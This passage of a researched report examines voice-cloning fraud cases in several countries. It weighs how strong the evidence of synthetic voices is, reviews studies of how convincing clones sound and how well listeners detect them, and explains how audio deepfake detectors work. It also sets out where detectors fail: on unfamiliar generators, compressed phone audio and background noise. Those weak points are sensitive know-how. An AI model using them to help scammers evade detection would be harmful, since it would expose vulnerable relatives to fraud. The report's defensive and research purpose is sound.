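An English-language case in the United States in May 2026 was similar. A man called a mother in Martinez, California, claimed a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played a panicked voice that told her it loved her and was scared. Then the voice cut off, and Arshad writes that the mother followed the man's orders for five hours. She wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places and drove to a grocery store to collect her daughter, who had been at work all day. The only evidence Arshad gives that the voice was cloned is the mother's certainty that it was her daughter's. The main differences from the Korean calls are the sum, about fourteen times larger, and the hours it took to collect.

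### Shock calls in Germany

German scammers also open calls with crying. An assistant to the head of the state criminal police office in Düsseldorf was woken at 3:30 a.m. by a call from a crying young woman who said she had caused a car accident. The assistant was sure it was her daughter, who was pregnant at the time. After a few minutes, another woman took over and claimed to be on night duty at the district court. Polizei NRW's *Cashing in by phone call*, a police magazine's account of the case, describes it as an ordinary shock call and does not mention AI. The case suggests that a victim's certainty about recognizing a relative's voice is weak evidence that the voice was cloned.

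The attempt in July 2026 in Kühlungsborn, on the Baltic coast, began similarly but involved a longer conversation. A supposed doctor told an 80-year-old woman that her granddaughter had caused a fatal accident and would go to prison unless someone paid €30,000 in bail. A woman posing as the victim's daughter then came on the line. According to Notebookcheck, the Rostock police said that the voice sounded so much like the daughter's that the victim at first believed the story. She went to fetch the money, but on the way to Rostock she happened to meet her real grandson, who called the police. The police were only passing on the victim's impression of the voice, and they did not say that anyone had cloned the daughter's voice.

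In October 2026, scammers told a 75-year-old woman in Rinteln, Lower Saxony, that her daughter had been in an accident and played her faked recordings of the daughter's voice, according to Heute's *Stundenlanger Telefon-Terror* (2026). They kept her on the phone for more than four hours, until she gave cash to a stranger. *Polizei-News Rinteln, 13.10.26* (2026) puts the loss at several thousand euros and includes a police appeal for witnesses.

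The word "recordings" suggests a prepared clip, as in South Korea, rather than a live conversation. But neither the headline account nor the appeal for witnesses explains how anyone knows the clip was fake. The police may have had a recording of the call, or they may have inferred that the voice was artificial because the victim believed she had heard her daughter, who had not been in an accident. The Düsseldorf case shows the flaw in that inference.

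Once someone has described a voice as AI-made, later accounts tend to repeat the description. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI-Generated Voice Used in Scam Call to Defraud Elderly Woman in Germany*, covers a failed attempt in the Bavarian town of Lichtenfels in 2025, in which callers used a daughter's voice and demanded €45,000 over a fatal accident she had supposedly caused. The monitor's software wrote the summary and classified the call as an AI incident because a news article had stated that the relatives' voices were faked with AI. A case can therefore be included without anyone having examined the voice, so a researcher who counts these entries is counting newspaper descriptions.

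### A thin trail in India

A florist in Kolkata, India, received two calls from an unknown number on the evening of 3 November 2026. The caller sounded like someone she had known for several years and described an emergency, so she sent 120,000 rupees. "Preliminary findings" suggest that the scammer may have collected samples of the acquaintance's voice to train cloning software, according to CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Scam* (2026).

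CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, took the story from the news site News Mobile. It does not identify who made the findings or what they examined, and it hedges the claim with "may have." This is at best a second-hand official statement.

CaraComp lists three other Indian victims. A 59-year-old in Hyderabad lost 140,000 rupees to someone posing as a nephew in Canada, a man in Shimla lost 200,000 to someone posing as an uncle, and a 25-year-old in Lucknow lost 44,500. The article places these cases "in November and December" but was published on 9 November, so at least some of the dates must be wrong or come from an earlier year. The cases may well be real, but the article isn't reliable enough to base an estimate on.

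### Migrants, travellers and distant relatives

Scammers sometimes choose victims by language. On 29 April 2026, Bavarian police reported three shock-call frauds completed in a single afternoon in Regensburg and Amberg. The callers spoke Russian in all three cases, and the victims were Russian-speaking pensioners. There is no evidence that the callers used a synthetic voice.

Notebookcheck argues that a caller who negotiates freely in Russian and responds to an 89-year-old's questions must be human. Such a conversation rules out a recording, but not voice conversion or a chatbot that speaks Russian. Still, the simplest explanation is that the gang employed Russian speakers. Russian-speaking callers can reach people who might hang up on an unexpected call in German, and who may be more inclined to trust someone speaking their own language.

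In 2025 the FBI warned about a fake-official scam in which callers pose as Chinese police and target Chinese speakers in the United States. As in most fake-official calls, a cloned voice would add almost nothing, and the language and choice of authority matter far more. An American bank clerk or neighbour probably can't tell whether a Chinese police warrant is genuine, and a migrant with family or property in China has reasons to worry about one even from abroad.

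AI could help scammers more with the language than with the voice in such scams. A gang with voice conversion still needs Russian speakers to call Russian pensioners in Bavaria, but software that writes or speaks Russian would remove that need.

Families are also easier to deceive when a relative is far away. In October 2024, a foreign criminal group demanded a ransom from two parents whose daughter was travelling in South Korea, and sent them a video in which she appeared to be a captive begging for help. Korean police said the group had used deepfake software to put her face into the video. The parents contacted their consulate and the Korean police and lost nothing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *‘I Kidnapped Your Daughter’... Beware of Kidnapping Scams Using Deepfake*.

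The evidence is an official statement, but it is stronger than in most phone cases because the parents had a file that investigators could examine, and because a stranger's face is much harder to mistake for a daughter's than a stranger's sobbing is. In the Hyderabad case, the "nephew" was supposedly in Canada, where an aunt or uncle could not easily check on him either.

### What recurs and what differs

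The cases differ a great deal in what the victim heard and how the money moved, as the main ones show side by side:

| Place and date | Whose voice | What the victim heard | Money | Evidence of a synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2025 | Defence minister | Phone conversation | Almost €1m by bank transfer, nearly all returned | Official statement |
| Italy, February 2026 | Lawyer whom the victim knew | Phone call, backed by WhatsApp and email | €95m by bank transfer, at least €36m missing | Official account in the press |
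| Hong Kong, 2024 | Finance chief and colleagues | Video call | HK$200m | Official statement |
| South Korea, 2026 (SBS) | Child | Crying | One mother paid three times | Expert analysis, method unknown |
| Kühlungsborn, July 2026 | Daughter | Phone conversation | €30,000 demanded, nothing lost | Victim's impression |
| Rinteln, October 2026 | Daughter | Recordings | Several thousand euros in cash | Press account of a police case, basis unclear |
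| Kolkata, November 2026 | Acquaintance | Two phone calls | 120,000 rupees | Second-hand "preliminary findings" |
| Martinez, May 2026 | Daughter | Short burst of panic | $5,400 wired to Mexico | Victim's impression |

The payment route explains much of the difference in the sums demanded. The Korean callers want a transfer that a parent can make from a phone while still on the line, which keeps the amount small but means no one has to visit the victim. The callers in Kühlungsborn and Lichtenfels demanded roughly a hundred times as much. In Rinteln, the scammers needed someone to collect the cash. The Italian gangs targeted people who could move millions on their own authority, and they needed foreign accounts to receive the money.

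These choices also affect what victims can recover. Banks and prosecutors froze much of the Italian money because every transfer left a trail, at least until the scammers bought cryptocurrency. In Rinteln, police were looking for anyone who might have seen the stranger.

The source of the pressure varies too. German victims fear that a relative will be taken to court and imprisoned, while Chinese speakers in America fear a police force overseas. In the Korean calls, the threat comes from a violent drunk rather than an authority. Moratti does not seem to have been afraid of anyone, and thought he was doing his government a discreet favour.

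In the Italian cases, scammers used WhatsApp to send messages in an important person's name. CaraComp says that Indian scammers use it to send fake payment receipts. Scammers in the German and Korean cases mostly needed only a telephone. Some callers also fake the number on the victim's screen. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes a July 2025 call to an American woman, Sharon Brightwell, whose phone showed her daughter's number before she heard a familiar voice. Such a victim has two reasons to believe the call, and can't easily say afterwards how much the voice contributed.

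Personal details also make the calls more convincing. The Korean callers knew schools and street names, and a parent who hears a stranger name her son's academy is already half convinced when the crying starts. This makes it hard to tell from individual cases how much more the scammers earned by using a synthetic voice. Measuring that would require comparing similar calls with and without one, and only the scammers have the data.

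These cases also come from a handful of countries and provide little evidence of how such scams work in Japanese, Spanish, Arabic or most African languages. Even within Europe, a country whose police publicly report every shock call will seem to have more of them than one whose police do not.

Across languages, scammers try to keep the victim from contacting the person they are impersonating. The victims in Rinteln and Martinez spent four and five hours on the phone, respectively, and the Korean callers insist that parents transfer the money without hanging up. Crosetto's friend discovered the scam by calling Crosetto. The mother in Martinez called her daughter only after paying.

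## How convincing are cloned voices, and in which languages?

In listening tests, people now tell synthetic speech from real speech only somewhat better than by guessing, and they usually judge a good clone and the real voice to be the same person. Most of these tests used English. How closely a clone resembles a person depends on the recording the scammer has and on that person's accent.

### How much of a recording does a clone need?

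The popular warning that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice comes partly from *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (January 2023). In that paper, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which imitates a speaker from a three-second sample. They tested it on audiobook readings and on VCTK, a set of clean studio recordings. A successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), was the first such system for which researchers claimed parity with human speech.

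McAfee's May 2023 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, put the same three-second figure next to the company's survey results, but the figure came from McAfee's own researchers, not from the people surveyed. The contents page of McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* lists sections on the survey's method and the cloning test, so Notebookcheck's complaint that McAfee never published its methodology is not quite right. However, both sections share a single page with the company's profile. Trend Micro, another security company, still used the figure in *AI Voice Cloning* (2026).

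Very short samples work fairly well if the recordings are clean. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated how closely clones resembled speakers in the VCTK speech dataset, and the average rating was 3.87 with two seconds of audio, 4.02 with six and 4.03 with eight. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) used software to score the similarity instead. The score dropped sharply for samples under two seconds and stopped improving at about four seconds.

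Everyday speech is harder to copy. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts*, a 2026 study from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues adapted two freely available systems, F5-TTS and StyleTTS2, to spontaneous speech recorded outside a studio. They tested each system with the longest clip they had of each speaker, 7.7 seconds on average, and with the shortest, 5.5 seconds on average. With the shorter clips, F5-TTS's similarity score fell from 0.35 to 0.24, though its words stayed just as clear. StyleTTS2's score fell from 0.19 to 0.14, and its word error rate in a speech recogniser's transcripts rose from 21% to 49%.

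Clip length may not explain all of that large drop, because the shortest clips may also have been worse in other ways, such as containing less varied speech. But a Turkish system also did better with longer samples. According to *Alania-2* (2026), its similarity score rose from 0.56 with a five-second sample to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. When the background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speaker, the system skipped between 29% and 49% of the words it was supposed to say.

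Three seconds of clean audio can give a recognisable likeness, but a noisy clip of that length often won't. Based on a reading of the research, a Notebookcheck journalist estimates that a clone needs ten to sixty seconds of clean, connected speech to stay convincing through a whole phone call. The estimate is not a measurement, but it seems reasonable. This requirement does not protect a defence minister with hours of speeches online, but it may protect a schoolchild who appears in one noisy video, unless the scammer needs only a few seconds of crying.

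### Which languages and accents do the systems copy well?

Developers report fairly even results across the languages they test. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports speaker similarity above 72% in all eleven languages tested. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (November 2026) covers many smaller languages, and the table shows its results for eight of them. A speech recogniser transcribed both the genuine recordings and the clones, and a speaker encoder scored how similar each clone was to its target.

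| Language | Word errors, real recordings | Word errors, clones | Similarity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 8.2% | 6.0% | 79.6 |
| Finnish | 12.9% | 10.6% | 77.8 |
| Romanian | 6.9% | 6.4% | 77.7 |
| Ukrainian | 6.3% | 6.3% | 76.0 |
| Greek | 16.7% | 9.7% | 75.5 |
| Hungarian | 18.7% | 11.2% | 75.3 |
| Hebrew | 29.0% | 13.3% | 72.8 |
| Bulgarian | 14.7% | 9.0% | 72.7 |

The recogniser transcribed most of the clones more accurately than it transcribed the real people. Its error rate on genuine Hebrew was more than twice its rate on cloned Hebrew, probably because cloned speech is clearer and more uniform than human speech and the recogniser handles ordinary Hebrew poorly. A low error rate shows that a clone is easy to understand, but it doesn't show that the clone would convince a native speaker. The similarity scores don't show this either, because a speaker encoder may give a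 high score to a voice with the right pitch and timbre but a foreign accent.

Most of the world's several thousand languages appear in no such test, and cloning in them may be much worse. In the text-to-audio-video study, similarity was also about 0.05 lower on average when the voice sample and the output were in different languages. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of how cloning systems perform under imperfect conditions, also found them less stable across languages.

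Accents are a clearer weakness. In *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recorded 86 non-native English speakers from 22 language backgrounds and cloned their voices with three widely used systems. They asked 177 Americans who spoke only English to rate the originals and the clones without knowing which was which. To the raters, the clones sounded more like native speakers than the originals did. One of the systems, Coqui-XTTS, gave every clone an accent that a classifier labelled as American, British, Canadian or similar. Giving the systems an average of 37 seconds of audio instead of a single sentence didn't fix this.

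Cloning also made the voices more alike. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise the speakers, and it identified the right person in 85% of the original clips. A second program, trained and tested on clones, was right only 53% of the time.

The listeners nevertheless said they would trust the clones more than the originals and would be more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them. This may help a scammer who uses a clone to deceive strangers, but a daughter may notice that her father has lost his Polish accent.

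Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, found something similar in Mandarin. They used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, from about 20 seconds of audio each. Sixty-seven native listeners found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for the accented speakers, but judged the accented clones to be less like the original speakers than the standard clones were.

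Cloning lowered one speaker encoder's similarity scores by about the same amount for standard and accented speakers, although people heard a difference. For standard speakers, the average score was about 0.66 between two genuine clips of the same person and 0.58 between a genuine clip and a clone. For accented speakers, the figures were 0.58 and 0.51. Developers who report only encoder scores could therefore overlook how badly their systems copy regional speech.

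Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region so that familiarity wouldn't affect the results. But the target of a family-emergency scam usually comes from the same region as the person being impersonated. Relatives would probably notice a missing accent more easily than the study's listeners did, at least if they were calm.

Some commercial systems keep accents better than others. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested clones of African, American, Australian, British and Indian English speakers. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent rated how accurately the clone reproduced it, giving ElevenLabs an average of 78.5% and Speechify 69%. In separate interviews, 26 people heard clones of their own voices. Several said Speechify had neutralised their accent or given them the wrong one, while eight said their ElevenLabs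 clone was indistinguishable from their own recording. The interviews took place in 2024, so today's systems may do better.

### Can listeners tell a synthetic voice from a real one?

Müller and Choong (2026) ran the largest experiment, an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Players hear one English clip at a time, decide whether it is real or fake, and then see the answer. The researchers collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, with fakes from 138 systems, and compared the results with those of a similar 2021 game, which had 472 players and 13 systems.

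Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the 72.9% in 2021, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift", in which people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have begun to distrust genuine recordings.

Their own numbers suggest that players did get worse at telling the two apart. If people had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips fake in general, and their accuracy on fakes would have risen. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from discrimination with a measure called d′:

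d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real clips called fake)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero, however suspicious they are. For all players together, d′ was about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. If players had kept their 2021 ability to tell real voices from fakes and become as suspicious as the 2026 players, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, not 71%.

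Some of the suspicion may also come from the game itself. Its design called for half of the clips to be genuine, but the overall accuracy of 68.7% is only possible if fakes made up a share w of the judgments, where

w = (68.7 − 64.1) / (71.2 − 64.1) ≈ 0.65

Players saw the answer after each clip, so they could have learned that "fake" was usually the better guess. This could explain part of the change, unless the 2021 game had the same imbalance. The genuine clips in 2026 also came from three different collections, and some may have sounded stranger than those in the earlier game. The fall in accuracy on real speech is therefore weaker evidence of a change in public trust than it first seems.

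Players caught 76.8% of the fakes from one family of mostly open systems, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. Müller works for both Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, and Resemble AI, which sells voice-cloning technology and whose products were among those tested. A finding that commercial voices are the most convincing is in Resemble AI's interest, but the researchers have published the individual judgments, so others can check it. Their detection software was correct about 94.5% of the time on the same task.

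Other experiments also found that people struggle to tell cloned voices from real ones. At Queen Mary University of London, Lavan and colleagues (2025) made clones from about four minutes of audio per voice. According to Notebookcheck, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 American listeners to mark every passage that sounded artificial. They marked only 8.3% of the speech in fully synthetic clips, against 3.6% in real ones. Listeners might recognize more than 8.3% of fakes in a simple real-or-fake test, since someone who suspects a whole clip may mark only its strangest moment. When a clip mixed real and synthetic speech, listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic parts, perhaps because they could compare the two, whereas the victim of a phone scam can compare the voice only with their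 memory of the real one.

The most relevant result for family-emergency scams comes from Barrington and colleagues (2025), who tested clones from a commercial system. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. The first judgment is closer to the one a grandmother makes on the phone, since she wants to know whether the caller is her grandson and probably isn't considering whether the voice is AI-generated.

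### Synthetic voices reading scam scripts

Most listening tests use neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of four scams, involving a bank, a tax office, a lottery and a prize. Human speakers and synthetic voices read the same lines, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips. The 22 American listeners each heard every clip and could answer "human", "AI" or "unsure".

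The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, with every "unsure" answer counted as a mistake. Because of that scoring, the result can't be fairly compared with a coin toss, although Bhatti and colleagues describe it as worse than chance. They also calculated d′, a measure of how well listeners can distinguish synthetic clips from human ones. It was near zero, which is a better reason to think the listeners couldn't tell them apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

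Listeners took pauses, breaths and an "um" as signs of a real person, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions. They also tended to distrust voices that were very smooth or monotone, including human ones. The listeners who had taken part in a security awareness programme, about 41%, got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

This small study used only two synthetic voices and two human ones, so an unusual speaker could have changed the result considerably. The synthetic voices were stock voices, not clones of anyone the listeners knew, which makes the test more relevant to scams that impersonate officials than to family-emergency scams.

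### Does it help to be a native listener?

In the 2021 game, native English speakers were better at catching fakes than other players. In 2026, Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native speakers. Older systems may have made mistakes in stress and pronunciation that native speakers noticed and that newer systems avoid, but nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a synthetic voice is no more likely to give scammers away when they call Russian-speaking pensioners in Russian than when they call them in German.

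Only a few studies compare languages directly. In an experiment by Mai and colleagues in 2023, listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, with no difference between English and Mandarin, according to Sun and colleagues. Those fakes came from older systems. Another study, by Frank and colleagues, compared English, German and Mandarin and found accuracy between 50% and 60%, depending on the language and the listener's nationality, according to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*

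According to Müller and Choong, San Segundo and colleagues did find that language and speaking style affect what listeners believe. They also found that people generally lean towards calling a voice real, whereas players in the 2026 game leaned towards suspicion. The difference suggests that a test's setup affects how trusting people are, so a single accuracy figure for "humans" doesn't mean much.

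The evidence does not show that speaking any particular language protects people from voice cloning. There is also far too little evidence to conclude that clones are equally convincing in every language, especially in those that developers rarely test.

### Would a frightened parent do better or worse?

Parents would probably be worse at telling a cloned voice from a real one if they believed their child was in danger. Nobody has tested this, and an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers deceive parents in this way.

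Gohsen and colleagues tested whether people could tell cloned voices from real ones while distracted. They cloned the voices of four newsreaders, using at least an hour of recordings of each, and played real and cloned clips to 30 people aged 20 to 36. In one condition, participants also watched digits on a screen and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 66% with this task and 68% without it, which is not a meaningful difference. When they watched news footage instead, accuracy rose to 75%.

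This result doesn't show that people under pressure judge voices just as well. The task was light, and only 11 of the 30 listeners found that it made judging the voices harder. Watching for a 3 is also very different from hearing a son cry. Erscoi and Kinnunen showed their listeners pleasant or upsetting pictures before each clip and found no main effect on detection, but a stock photograph can't produce much fear either.

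Participants in laboratory studies know that some clips are fake and can often replay them, whereas a parent who picks up the phone isn't listening for a fake, hears the voice once, and may have to decide within minutes what to do. Phone lines also remove some of the high frequencies in a voice and add distortion, so an odd sound could just as easily come from a bad connection.

The little evidence available suggests that knowing a person's voice offers limited protection against a clone, even though the clone might miss that person's accent or pet phrases. Gohsen and colleagues report that when Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor whose voice their participants knew, people recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. Expecting a particular person may also make a listener overlook differences. The Dominican callers persuaded hundreds of grandparents without cloning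 any voices, and the assistant in Düsseldorf was sure that a crying stranger was her daughter.

A real call gives the victim more evidence than a 15-second clip because they can ask questions. Scammers limit this advantage by quickly handing the call to a "lawyer" or "doctor".

### Listening carefully, or calling back

Advice on how to recognise a fake voice by ear is no longer reliable. Notebookcheck reviewed six signs that German advice columns commonly list. Two of them, missing background noise and missing breathing sounds, are not on the federal security agency's page from which most of the list comes. Notebookcheck judged three others, including a metallic sound and a delay, to be outdated. Such lists can also mislead people, since listeners in a study by Bhatti and colleagues trusted synthetic voices for hesitating and doubted human ones for speaking smoothly.

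Even a fairly good listener would raise too many false alarms. If one in a hundred calls from a distressed relative were a clone, someone as accurate as the players in the 2026 game would catch 71% of the clones but also suspect 36% of the genuine callers. That is about fifty real relatives suspected for every clone caught, and one of them may be in hospital and need help. Listening for a synthetic voice also doesn't help against a human impostor.

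Calling back avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounded. German police advise people to hang up and ring the relative, or someone else they trust, on a number they already know. The number should come from an address book, since scammers can fake the number shown on the screen. This also works against a fake official if the victim looks up the bank's or police station's number independently. Calling back works equally well in any language and against a clone, an actor or a recording.

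A family can also agree on a code word. The person answering can ask for it during the call, which helps if the real relative isn't picking up. But a frightened person may forget the word or accept an excuse for why the caller doesn't know it. Police also suggest asking about something only the real relative would know, such as an old nickname for the family dog. The name of a child's school wouldn't work, because the Korean callers already knew it.

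Neither of these methods has been tested in controlled experiments the way listening has, and neither works if the victim doesn't use it. Scammers work hard to keep victims from using them, as the hours-long calls in Rinteln and Martinez showed. Families are therefore better off agreeing in advance that anyone who calls in an emergency will be hung up on and called back, so that a grandmother doesn't feel she is abandoning her grandson by hanging up. If he doesn't answer, she should call another relative or the police before she pays anyone.

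## How do voice detectors work, and what makes them fail?

A voice detector can pick up traces of synthesis that people can't hear. On one standard test, the best detector now makes fewer than one mistake per thousand clips. Errors rise sharply when a fake comes from an unfamiliar generator, when someone plays it through a loudspeaker, or when it fills only a small part of the recording.

### From sound to score

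Many research detectors combine a speech model, XLS-R, with a classifier, AASIST. Zhou and Wang (2026) used a published version of this pair in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*. Their program first trims each recording to about four seconds, or repeats it if it is shorter, to get 64,600 measurements of the sound wave at 16,000 per second. XLS-R divides these into short overlapping frames, one every 20 milliseconds, and turns each frame into a vector of 1,024 numbers, producing about 200 vectors per recording.

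XLS-R is a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from unlabelled recordings. During training, developers hide parts of each recording, and the model has to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. To do this well, it has to learn how speech sounds normally follow one another. The developers used 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages and didn't need to label any of it "real" or "fake".

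AASIST then looks for traces of synthesis across time and frequency. It represents the clip as two sets of points, one for moments in time and one for frequency bands. (With XLS-R in front, the second set stands for learned features instead of frequency bands.) A technique called graph attention calculates how strongly each point should influence the others, so an oddity in one band can count for more when it coincides with an oddity at a particular moment. The last layer produces two numbers, ℓ_real and ℓ_fake, and the score is the difference between them:

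s = ℓ_real − ℓ_fake

Here a high score s means the voice is probably genuine, and the detector labels it fake if s falls below the threshold. Developers train the detector by running labelled real and fake clips through it and adjusting the network so that real clips score high and fake clips score low.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several detector designs on the same Mandarin recordings. An older detector based on hand-designed measurements of the spectrum had an equal error rate (EER) of 12.43%. AASIST alone had an EER of 1.37%, and adding XLS-R lowered it to 0.83%.

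### What the traces are

Most generators finish with a *vocoder*, which turns a coarse description of the sound into a sound wave. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* that vocoder traces are concentrated between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, and that people don't notice them. Vocoders can also leave small breaks in phase (how the waves at different frequencies line up in time), and human ears are not very sensitive to these. Other traces come from earlier stages. Sun and colleagues explain that generators learn to minimise their average error, so they drift towards a typical voice and lose some of the features particular to one person's throat and mouth.

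Unlike detectors, people judge a voice by cues such as its rhythm, wording and breathing. Sun and colleagues describe a comparison in which people recognised genuine speech more often than several detectors did, and caught some robotic-sounding fakes that the detectors missed.

A detector's verdict on an edited recording may depend little on the edited words. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested ARCAS, a detector sold by their own company, Neural Defend, on sentences in which software had replaced a single word. ARCAS caught only 31% to 37% of these edits. It caught 100% of the same edits when the whole file had also passed through the editing software's codec, a program that compresses sound and rebuilds it, because it was detecting the codec's marks across the file rather than the forged word.

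Genuine speech can carry codec marks too, if it has been compressed. According to the 2026 paper *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, detectors trained on codec-rebuilt speech as examples of fakes learn to associate those marks with fakery, which makes them more likely to flag genuine compressed speech as fake.

### How researchers rank detectors

ASVspoof is a series of public contests in detecting synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 edition, which used English audiobook readings by about 2,000 people. Contributors made fakes with 32 attack methods and tuned many of them against trial detectors. Contestants could train and tune their systems on 16 of the methods. The final test used the other 16, though some were modified versions of earlier ones. The organisers also ran many of the test clips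 through phone and internet codecs.

AASIST without a pretrained speech model had an equal error rate (EER) of 29.12%. The best entry limited to the official training data reached 8.61%, and the best entry allowed to use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.59%.

The organisers ranked entries by a weighted cost instead of by EER:

cost = 1.9 × (false-alarm rate) + (missed-fake rate)

The weight of 1.9 comes from treating a missed fake as ten times as costly as a false alarm and assuming that 5% of clips are fake, since (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. If only one call in a thousand used a clone, the same formula would give a weight of about 100. A detector for phone calls would then need a much lower false-alarm rate than one built to win this contest.

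Commercial detectors have since done far better. Selvarajan and colleagues report an EER of 0.14% for ARCAS, with 521 errors in 680,774 clips. They also cite EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% for four competitors on the public leaderboard *Speech DF Arena* (2025). The comparison with the 2024 entries is not quite fair, because several of the generators in the test are public and companies can now use them to make training data, an advantage that contestants who used only the official data did not have.

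The 2026 AT-ADD contest put more emphasis on realistic recordings (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, *AT-ADD*, 2026). The organisers gave contestants fakes from 20 generators and tested their detectors on fakes from 25 others, plus two sets of fakes replayed through loudspeakers. The genuine speech came from more than 11,000 people and from devices such as phones, smart glasses and in-car systems. The organisers also changed the speed, volume or bandwidth of roughly a fifth of the test clips.

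The organisers scored entries by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for fake and real speech, where 100% is perfect. The F1 score for fakes combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct. The organisers' own XLS-R and AASIST system scored 99.70% on the 20 familiar generators but 76.73% on the final test. The winning team, WaveShield, reached 90.71% by averaging the scores of three detectors, and the next two teams scored just under 87%.

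Detectors made some of their worst errors on genuine speech. On one collection of real recordings, the top five systems correctly identified between 17% and 80% of the clips as genuine. Scores also varied by language, but the voice generator and the recording conditions affected them too.

### Unfamiliar generators

Hong and colleagues' best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on generators from its training data and 24.84% on eight newer text-to-speech systems. The second test had only 326 clips, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. Many of those clips came from demonstrations of closed systems and may have differed from the training data in ways other than the generator used.

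Results on ASVspoof 5 show the same pattern with far more data. For the detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), the EER ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% across attacks, but only from 2.88% to 4.48% across codecs. The detector in *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) had an EER below 8% on most attacks but above 20% on two.

Older speech generators can still be hard to detect. One of the hardest attacks for both detectors used an off-the-shelf text-to-speech system that predated the contest. This attack accounted for nearly half of the fakes that ARCAS missed.

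Detectors also often miss fakes made with BigVGAN, a vocoder. AT-ADD's top five systems caught 73% of BigVGAN fakes on average, their worst result for any generator. Of the 665 fakes ARCAS missed in its test on *SpeechFake*, a dataset from Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025), 635 came from BigVGAN. In those clips, the vocoder had rebuilt a real recording without changing the words or the speaker, so there was little to detect except the marks the vocoder left. Rebuilding a recording this way would not help a scammer, who needs new words, but a text-to-speech system can use the same vocoder as its final stage.

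### Phone lines, noise and loudspeakers

A traditional phone line carries sound between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, so it removes the entire band in which vocoder traces are concentrated. Newer mobile calls can carry up to about 7,000 Hz. On both, a codec then discards more detail to save data. According to *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), detectors trained on clean recordings rely on subtle cues that the codec distorts or erases.

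Detectors can lose much of their accuracy when audio is compressed or sampled at a lower rate. The codec paper tested a detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake English clips of public figures from the internet. Its EER was 8.28% on the original files, 10.94% after ordinary compression to 24 kilobits per second, and 25.13% at 12 kilobits. The error rate of the detector in *SONAR* (2025) rose from about 6% to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing, as the sampling rate fell from 16,000 to 4,000 measurements per second. But the lowest rate preserves only sound below 2,000 Hz, which is considerably worse than a phone line.

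Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that compressing audio at low data rates with two neural-network codecs mainly made genuine speech look fake, rather than making fakes look real.

Some traces of synthetic speech survive a phone line. On ASVspoof 5, ARCAS had an equal error rate of 0.05% on uncompressed clips and 0.13% on clips in the narrowband format of older mobile calls. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* found that measurements of the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, gave nearly the same error rate in seven phone and codec conditions. This resonance lies well within the frequency range of a phone line, but the measurements were too weak to use alone.

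Developers therefore seem able to largely solve the problem of phone bandwidth, at least for audiobook readings on mostly simulated lines. ARCAS scored 99.93% accuracy on 4,524 clips from the testing company Podonos, which has also released two phone-quality versions of the set that may be a harder test. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), nobody had published results on those versions by November 2026.

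Background noise increased errors more in Hong and colleagues' tests. When the noise had a tenth of the power of the speech, their detector's EER rose from 0.83% to 16.24%.

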